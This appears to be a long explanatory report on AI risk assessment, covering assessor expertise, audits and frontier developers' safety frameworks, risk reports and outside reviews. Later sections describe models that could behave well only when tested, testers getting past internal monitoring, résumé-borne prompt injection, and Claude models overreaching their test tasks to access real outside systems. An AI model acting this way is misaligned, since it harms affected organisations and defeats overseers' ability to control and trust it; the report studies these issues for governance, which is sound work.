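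The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks providers and users of open-source AI to consider its specific risks, but doesn't list them. One risk is that the chain may download an altered copy of the model. The chain should get the model from the original developer and check the file against the developer's published digital fingerprint, if there is one. It should also record the exact version in its own bill of materials. The model card may be the only documentation available.

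Open-weight models also have the advantage that a downloaded copy doesn't change unless its user changes it, so the chain could test one version thoroughly and keep it for years. It loses this advantage if it rents the model from a hosting company, which may replace the version or alter how it runs. The host is then a supplier, and the chain should ask it for notice of changes.

Models from the same developer can behave differently. Gao and colleagues tested two open-weight models that Meta released within five months of each other in 2024. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the largest racial gap of all fourteen models, while Llama 3.3 70B had no significant racial gap but significantly favoured women. If the IT department switched to the smaller model to save money, it would have to repeat the whole assessment.

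## What expertise does a risk assessment need?

The hotel chain's assessment needed people who knew recruitment, discrimination law, statistics and software testing. It also needed a community job service to point out that many applicants had learned their trade overseas. Few organisations employ one person who knows all of this, and a small clinic may have nobody who knows most of it. Assessors rarely notice the gaps in their own knowledge, because the hazards they miss never appear in the register.

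### What the standards require

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to name the people accountable for each AI system, for testing, for oversight of other companies' systems and for complaints. For each person, the organisation should define the competencies the job requires and the authority it carries, and provide skilled staff and enough resources. In the earlier Australian standard, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that leaders cannot delegate or outsource their accountability. A clinic can hire a consultant to assess its message assistant, but its leaders are still accountable if a patient takes the wrong dose.

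Expertise does little good if the people who have it lack the authority to get their advice followed. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation, much simpler than AI, to decide whether the government had overpaid people's welfare benefits. The calculation spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this method did not comply with the law. The scheme went ahead anyway, and the government pursued more than 400,000 people for debts it later had to cancel or repay.

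ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", so a course attendance certificate is weak evidence of it. Cyberday, a company that helps others comply with the standard, says clause 7.2 requires the organisation to set a level of competence for each relevant role and confirm that people meet it through education, training or experience. The organisation must also close any gaps, check that the training worked, and keep records. But the standard avoids specific guidance on processes such as risk management, so the organisation largely decides for itself what a competent assessor needs to know.

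NIST puts more weight on the make-up of the team. Under its Govern function, a team that varies in demographics, disciplines, experience and background should inform decisions about risk. Under Map, the organisation records who took part. The current revision of the framework may remove the demographic part, but NIST's reason for it is practical. NIST's *Audience* (2023) argues that varied teams share their ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, which makes problems easier to find.

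### Matching knowledge to the steps

Each step of an assessment depends on some kinds of knowledge more than others:

| Kind of knowledge | Steps that need it most | A question it answers for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of use | Scope, identification, severity | Which wrong doses are dangerous? |
| Machine learning and testing | Analysis, acceptance tests, monitoring | Do the test messages resemble real ones? |
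| Safety engineering and facilitation | Identification | How do the nightly copy and the hourly target combine? |
| Security | Identification, controls | What could a hostile message make the assistant do? |
| Law and rights | Criteria, treatment | Which limits is the clinic not free to set? |
| Statistics and forecasting | Analysis, evaluation | How far can anyone trust "0.54 injuries a year"? |
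| Human factors | Controls, monitoring | Will tired clinicians read the warning? |
| Experience of affected people | Identification, criteria | How does a patient understand "take as needed"? |

One person can cover several rows. Human factors, the study of how people use systems, is easy to leave out because no single department is responsible for it. NIST's *Appendix A* places this work throughout the AI lifecycle.

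A team without domain knowledge can build an accurate system that measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (*Science*, 2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used predicted health care costs as a measure of illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed the problem, but someone who knew which patients struggle to get care might have questioned the measure during scoping.

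A hospital without testing expertise can end up relying on performance figures that don't apply to its own patients. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Epic's documents, the model had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on about 27,700 of their hospital's patients and found that the chance was 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

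Safety engineering seems to be the discipline AI teams most often lack. None of the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed was an expert in it, and Ziosi and colleagues find that its methods are still rarely applied to frontier AI. A team without this training tends to check parts one at a time, which is how the clinic could overlook the effect of a rising hourly target. The need for security knowledge is just as easy to overlook. A recruiter has no particular reason to suspect that a résumé contains instructions to the software, yet in Roy and colleagues' tests such instructions nearly always worked when controls were weak.

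Knowing a subject well does not make someone good at estimating probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation, with 272 experts. It cautions that they were specialists in AI risk, "not forecasters with a track record of accurate predictions". The experts also rated only risks in their own areas, which they may worry about more than other people do. In the clinic, a pharmacist can judge what a double dose does to a patient but may be far off about how often it happens. The clinic could pair her with someone who works with data, and later check her estimates against its records.

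People affected by a system can notice a failure that its makers never looked for. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software did not register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru later tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. In 2018 they reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

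Personal experience reveals only some hazards, though. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States using 24 scenarios based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a system's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that came from earlier decisions, such as how a developer collected its data. Patients can tell the clinic what a reply led them to do, but the clinic also needs someone else to ask where the medication list came from.

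### Do varied teams find more hazards?

Mixed teams tend to find more hazards because their members notice different things. Suppose a system has 20 hazards and each assessor working alone finds eight. Three assessors would together find about 16 if their findings were unrelated, but only eight if they all noticed the same things. Real teams fall somewhere in between. On this reasoning, a clinic with two data scientists would probably gain more from adding a receptionist than from adding a third data scientist.

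People who build AI mostly agree with the argument. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 software professionals from four AI projects at one company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diversity helped teams spot bias, bring empathy to their work and think more broadly. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), practitioners reported that uniform teams were less likely to question the assumptions in their data and requirements.

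These findings are interviewees' opinions about teams, and the study did not count what the teams found. De Souza Santos and colleagues chose the projects partly for convenience and had no uniform team for comparison. They asked what role diversity plays in dealing with bias, so an interviewee who thought diversity made no difference might have had little to say. They also cite earlier work in which varied teams were often more creative but sometimes had misunderstandings and conflict that slowed their decisions. Failures like the cost-based algorithm still make a good case for including several disciplines, but there is much less evidence on how many hazards a varied team finds that a uniform one would miss.

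Even a well-chosen group can fail to use what its members know. In open discussion, people have to wait for others to finish, and some keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites these problems as reasons to use structured methods. A facilitator can reduce both by having everyone write down hazards alone before the group discusses them. The nurse who knows that her colleagues skim the drafts will find it easier to write that on a card than to say it in front of her manager.

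### Can templates and AI tools replace specialists?

Non-specialists can produce a long list of risks if they have a structure to follow. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) gave a template called the Futures Wheel to 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams. Each team started from the idea of an AI companion and repeatedly asked what would happen next, moving from immediate effects to second- and third-order ones. Five teams began with risks that AI practitioners had suggested, and the other six with the same number of risks from a network of AI agents playing roles such as parent, pharmacist and product manager.

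| Average number of risks per team | Started from practitioners' list | Started from AI agents' list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effects | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order effects | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order effects | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the AI-generated list found more risks to society and more risks in how people interact with the chatbot. The teams with the practitioners' list found slightly more privacy and security risks. But the comparison covered only the number and type of risks and included no ratings, so it doesn't show how many of the extra ones deserved attention. It also involved only 11 teams and one product.

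An earlier stage of the same research gives a reason to keep human specialists. In workshops without AI assistance, 45 practitioners listed 244 risks. Zhou and colleagues found matches for only 108 of these (44%) in the output of their AI systems. They also used only the matched risks to score the AI systems for novelty, so the highly rated "novel" risks were ones that people had already raised.

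AI assistance may help least where an assessment most needs expertise. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 participants, some with AI assistance and some without. AI assistance improved the assessment of a chatbot companion, but they found only limited improvement for a system that allocates donated kidneys. Newer models may do better on the kidney case. Participants used the AI less while generating ideas than when grouping them and planning mitigations, and preferred to decide for themselves when to consult it. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour in its subtitle, "AI Agents for Breadth, Experts for Judgment".

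A receptionist at the clinic can therefore make a useful first list of hazards with a template and a chatbot, but a pharmacist still has to decide which entries could injure someone and add the missing ones.

### Owners, challengers and auditors

Large companies commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines. The people who run an activity are responsible for its risks. A separate risk or compliance team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. In the clinic, the manager who introduced the assistant would be responsible for the risk, a senior pharmacist who does not report to that manager could challenge the assessment, and an auditor could review the records once a year.

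AI guidance contains similar separations. NIST consider it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. ISO/IEC define an audit as a "systematic and independent process" and allow an outside party to carry out an organisation's internal audit.

The separation matters most just before a release. Suppose the clinic's acceptance test allows up to 10 outdated doses in 200 drafts, and a week before launch the test finds 14. (These figures are invented.) The manager has promised the launch date to the clinic's owners and could easily persuade herself that the sample was unlucky. If the true error rate is 7%, a rerun with fresh test prescriptions has about a one in six chance of passing by luck. With five reruns, she would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one pass without falsifying anything.

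A challenger who has the power to delay the launch can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance. An auditor can later check that the failed test is still on file. Neither will achieve much if the challenger's pay or promotion depends on the manager. NIST's playbook, in a copy on myctrl.tools, gives a related warning that unstated incentives can override the benefits of a diverse team without commitment from senior leaders.

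If the separation goes so far that the risk team writes the whole assessment, the manager may come to see the risks as the team's concern and stop looking for them herself. The owner should therefore write the first draft, since she knows the work best, and the challenger should look for faults in it.

### Training and the people who audit

Training should depend on the job. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected leaders to understand the risks and benefits of AI to their organisation, and the people responsible for each system to have deeper technical skills. The current Australian guidance also covers training for staff who buy AI systems, handle personal information, or operate and shut down a system. At the clinic, the staff who need training include whoever is on duty on a Saturday when the assistant starts giving outdated doses.

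A general course on AI may not be enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken one and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The clinic could test whether its training works by giving staff a description of a system with a known hazard, before and after the training, and seeing whether they find it. The results would be better evidence of competence for its ISO/IEC 42001 records than an attendance list.

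Auditors need to be competent too. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the companies that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001. Its final draft has clauses on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence and experience, the use of outside technical experts, and how to calculate the time an audit needs. The time calculation is important because an auditor who competes on price has a reason to finish quickly. According to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), the standard also addresses problems AI presents in areas such as ethics, data quality and transparency.

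ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates more reliable, but a certificate still covers only the management system. An auditor can check that the clinic recorded its pharmacist's qualifications without knowing whether she judged the doses correctly.

### What a small organisation can do

Qualified people are scarce, although the size of the shortage is hard to estimate. BSI (2025), the British standards body, describes AI management certification as a new market, and Murray and colleagues recruited only about a fifth of the cybersecurity experts they approached. The shortage probably affects smaller firms most. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre reports falling confidence in responsible AI among Australian organisations with 20 to 99 employees.

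A small clinic can still do much of the work alone. Its staff know better than a consultant what patients ask, which drugs are dangerous to confuse and when the clinic is busiest. They can write the scope, trace how a prescription reaches a draft, log every error they correct and name someone who has authority to switch the assistant off. The Centre publishes a shorter version of its guidance for small businesses and charities.

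Clinics can do other work more cheaply by sharing it. If ten clinics use the same product, they could commission one test for $30,000 and pay $3,000 each. They could also pool their near misses and patient panels. Two clinics could review each other's assessments, so that someone outside each clinic's hierarchy challenges its work. But a shared test covers only what the clinics have in common, so each clinic still has to check its own records link and staffing.

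The clinic should spend its money where a mistake would be serious and its own staff could not recognise it. Legal advice, security testing and the design of the acceptance test are good candidates. A day with an experienced facilitator may also be more useful than a long written report, because the clinic's staff supply most of the knowledge. If the clinic can't afford this help, it can choose a use for AI that takes less expertise to assess. For example, an assistant that answers only questions about opening hours can still be wrong, but assessing it doesn't require a pharmacist.

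### The case for outside assessors

Outside assessors are not under pressure to meet a launch date, and they may have seen similar systems fail. NIST notes that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. For example, researchers who did not work for Epic made the sepsis model's weakness at Michigan public.

Critics reply that outsiders lack access and don't know how the organisation works. A consultant who received only the vendor's documents and a test login would probably never learn about the clinic's nightly copy. Staff may also be less frank with a stranger. And an assessor whom the organisation chooses and pays has a commercial reason to please it, so an outsider is not necessarily independent.

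The access an assessor needs depends on the hazard. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure errors in face classification with a set of photographs and ordinary access to the products. The Michigan researchers needed hospital records, which they had because they worked for one of the developer's customers. This made them independent of the developer but gave them inside knowledge of how the model performed on their own patients. For hazards that come from staffing, incentives or the links between systems, an outsider needs still more access, including private conversations with staff.

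The clinic can get most of the benefit by using both its own staff and an outsider. The staff should trace the workflow and list the hazards. The outsider should then retest the most serious ones, with access to the logs, the failed tests and the people who use the assistant, and should report to the clinic's leaders rather than to the manager who wants to launch the assistant.

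## How do frontier AI developers assess risk under their own frameworks?

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly assess those models themselves, under policies they wrote. These policies, called frontier AI frameworks, cover a narrower range of harms than the standards a clinic or a hotel chain would use. They address catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that people can no longer control, but not harms such as wrongly rejecting job applicants. They also follow a different method, in which the developer tests what a model can do and the results determine which safeguards it needs.

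### From Seoul to company policies

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By 2025, twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The idea became an international promise at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies from places including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced that leading developers without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France. The update notes to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) list more organisations that signed later.

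The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. Most companies defined their thresholds by a model's capabilities, though the commitments also let them use an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model.

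### The steps of a framework

The frameworks use different terms, but a developer goes through roughly the same steps under each. Anthropic's approach to chemical and biological weapons, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a typical example:

1. The developer chooses a few severe risks. One of Anthropic's is that a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons.
2. It models how the harm could happen, which means working out who would cause it and what stops them today. Anthropic considers people with a basic technical background, who lack the know-how to make known weapons. It also considers well-funded teams that want new ones and would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.
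3. It sets a capability threshold at the point where a model would remove that obstacle. For people with a basic background, this is a model that could significantly help them obtain and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
4. It tests new models against the threshold, using exam-style questions, longer tasks, and sometimes trials in which some volunteers have the model and others do not. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, or they will underestimate it.
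5. It applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic's include filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model itself.
6. Senior managers decide whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decision and report it to the board.

A developer does not always know whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was a sensible way to handle an unclear test result, and it burdened Anthropic far less than withholding the model would have.

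### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has had more trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research than any other threshold. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, other dangerous abilities could appear faster than a developer could test for them or build safeguards.

Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate, with automated research as a plausible and substantial cause, so that even greater acceleration seems likely.

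In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Tools that doubled each researcher's output might fall well short of this, because researchers would still have to wait for computing time to run their experiments.

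Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version covers effects that cancel out. If AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, progress continues at the normal rate and the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that the trend may continue. But if the shortage ended, the pace could double without any further improvement in the models, and the threshold would have given no warning.

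Anthropic and its outside reviewer soon disagreed about whether its models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated the next day, in a filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

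Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of a company's research. But Anthropic's policy uses the same threshold to decide which models count as "highly capable", and some of the company's duties apply only to those models. For example, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. Because the rate of progress is a property of the company, not of any one model, it is unclear which model becomes "highly capable" when the rate doubles.

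As matching safeguards, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, check its models' behaviour systematically, and attempt ambitious security projects. It recommends a much stronger standard for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet it alone. Under that standard, developers should make a strong argument that using or stealing their models will not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover teams backed by leading states and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive.

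### The promise to pause

Anthropic promised more in the first version of its policy than it does now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level, regardless of what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a rewritten policy (Anthropic, 2026).

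Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. The total risk depends on all developers, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

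Two conditional promises took the old one's place:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | To match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |

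Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risk that competitors already create, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members, must approve.

A lone pause would do little about the risk from other developers' models. But every developer can make that argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. The conditions are also hard to verify, because they depend on competitors' unpublished models and safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Under the old promise, staff and outsiders needed to know only whether Anthropic's own mitigations were adequate, which was already difficult.

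OpenAI had already allowed for a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

### How the company frameworks compare

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published new framework documents in 2026. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

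| Developer | Current documents | Severe risks covered | Main change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Conditional promises to delay; regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. The 2026 document has its own list | A separate document for legal requirements |
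| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research | Stronger security against misuse; a governance section |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Loss of control added to the list |

A "misaligned" AI system here is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic is the only one of the four without a separate threshold for cyberattacks, although it tests its models' hacking abilities and releases them with cyber safeguards.

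OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each risk category. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open routes that did not exist before. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds this structure more sensible than the previous version's, but objects that the framework is a weak commitment because it does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

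OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The earlier Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026). The new document has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for loss of control, and for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Fortune reported that it planned to deal with that risk through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and monitoring how people use its models. Only the new framework therefore lists manipulation as a severe risk, although both cover the same models.

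Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without additional mitigations. The April revision raised the security required for misuse risks, to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers this an improvement but calls the new governance section thin. It also notes that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

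Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from specific catastrophic outcomes in each of its risk areas, much as STPA begins with the losses to avoid. Meta published the framework with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta describes the framework as more rigorous than its first one.

### The EU code's safety chapter

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may decline to sign, as Meta did that month, but the AI Act still binds them.

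A signatory writes a framework, identifies systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and applies safety and security measures. These steps are closer to ISO 31000 than the companies' own frameworks are. The signatory must assess CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, the same four risks that OpenAI's 2026 document covers. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

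In addition to testing the model, the signatory must gather information about the risk from other sources, model how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. It sends the results to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model, and reports serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Signatories can still use capability-based tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so the chapter adds to the developers' existing method.

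### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for their regulators. AI developers have borrowed the idea because a model's test results can no longer show that it is safe once it scores well on every dangerous task. The developer then has to argue that something else, such as monitoring or the model's own tendencies, prevents the harm.

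Anthropic has moved in stages from fixed tests towards arguments about risk. Its 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold. In October 2024 it replaced predefined tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In 2026 it stopped specifying lists of controls for future models. Anthropic found that fixed tests went out of date and that frequent testing left too little time for better methods. But it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether an argument is "strong" than to check whether Anthropic ran its tests on time.

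Anthropic now publishes risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for these reports, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's current policy requires a report every three to six months. It must describe each threat, the evidence about the models and the mitigations. Unlike a capability test, it must also assess the risk that remains and explain whether the benefits justify it.

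Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, runs to 186 pages. Its case on misalignment consists of eight claims, which include:

- the models probably cannot do much harm covertly;
- the misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm;
- severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
- misalignment that appears only in certain contexts can be expected to do little harm;
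- if a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent it.

The report supports "very unlikely" in the third claim with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each support a rating of "unlikely" for hidden misalignment. Experiments with deliberately flawed training and a review of how Anthropic trained these models each support "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments could support "very unlikely" if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because a model that recognises when it is being tested could weaken all four by behaving well during tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. The clinic's three filters have the same weakness because they all rely on the same outdated medication list.

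Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. The review may catch errors of reasoning, but it is poor evidence on whether Claude is misaligned.

### What METR found

METR has reviewed several of these reports and reached less favourable conclusions than Anthropic did. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

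In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like the report's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than readers would think.

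If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, the argument that it is low weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic would then depend on its monitoring, which outside testers have already got past. METR lists two exercises in which a tester spent three weeks attacking parts of a company's internal monitoring. One was at Anthropic in March 2026. The other was at OpenAI in October, where the tester worked with a colleague from another organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

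The terms of a review affect how far readers can rely on it. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. For the November study of research speed, METR saw far more private data but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers can therefore see METR's overall conclusions but cannot check them.

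Outside assessment is also spreading beyond Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that work inside the companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Someone who assesses several companies can compare their safeguards, which is impossible from one company's report alone.

### Departures from standard risk management

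ISO 31000 calls for an estimate of likelihood and consequences, but frontier developers mostly use a model's capability as a proxy for its risk. Capability can be a poor proxy, because a model above a capability threshold may be less dangerous behind good filters than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download and modify.

Developers also start from a preset list of hazards, while most standards expect the assessor to search for them. For example, the death of the teenager after months of conversations with ChatGPT fits none of the categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has other policies for such cases, but the framework alone is not a full risk assessment.

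Developers also give little attention to where a model will be used. A hospital and a games studio can use the same model, and the developer makes one release decision for both. The main exception is use inside the developer's own company. Anthropic expects its threshold for misaligned AI to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and tested.

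The developers have good reasons for parts of this approach. There are no data on how often AI has helped to cause an epidemic, and waiting for them would be reckless. A developer can test a general-purpose model's abilities before release, but it cannot inspect every customer's use of the model. A short list of risks also keeps scarce experts working on irreversible harms.

These reasons do not justify all the departures. The lack of accidents makes probabilities uncertain, but researchers have estimated AI's effect on cybercrime, using wide ranges and explicit assumptions. A developer can also start with a list of known dangers and then search for others, as signatories of the EU code must do. Capability thresholds are best justified as an early screen, like the Australian triage questions, for deciding which models need a full assessment.

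### A hazard in the tests themselves

In 2026, several models caused harm, or could have, while developers were still testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One evaluation partner had built the test environments. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the open internet.

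The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability. That left isolation as the main protection, and the testers wrongly assumed it was working. Claude's judgment did not make up for the error. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

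The faults also took a long time to find. Anthropic did not discover one incident from January 2026 until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had found three incidents but missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff came across the fourth incident while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

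A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a different cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The mistake was assuming that the model would stay within its task, so checking the connection would not have helped. When the Institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, according to the Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

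*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two tendencies in Anthropic's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in system cards before the incidents, so it already had evidence of the underlying hazard. But it seems not to have assessed the test as a whole system that included a partner, a network and a model known to overreach. A HAZOP team might have found the problem by applying the guideword "more" to the model's network access and asking what such a model would do with more access.

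The Institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic notified the affected parties, announced changes to its security and alignment work, and planned an independent review with METR. The problem extends beyond one company. METR reports that its president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about patterns across the industry and about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

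Before loading a model, testers can easily check that the test environment is isolated by trying to reach an outside address from it. Checking the model's restraint is much harder, because the most informative test would use a situation that the model treats as real but that the testers must be certain is not.

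## What makes organisations follow a standard that is voluntary?

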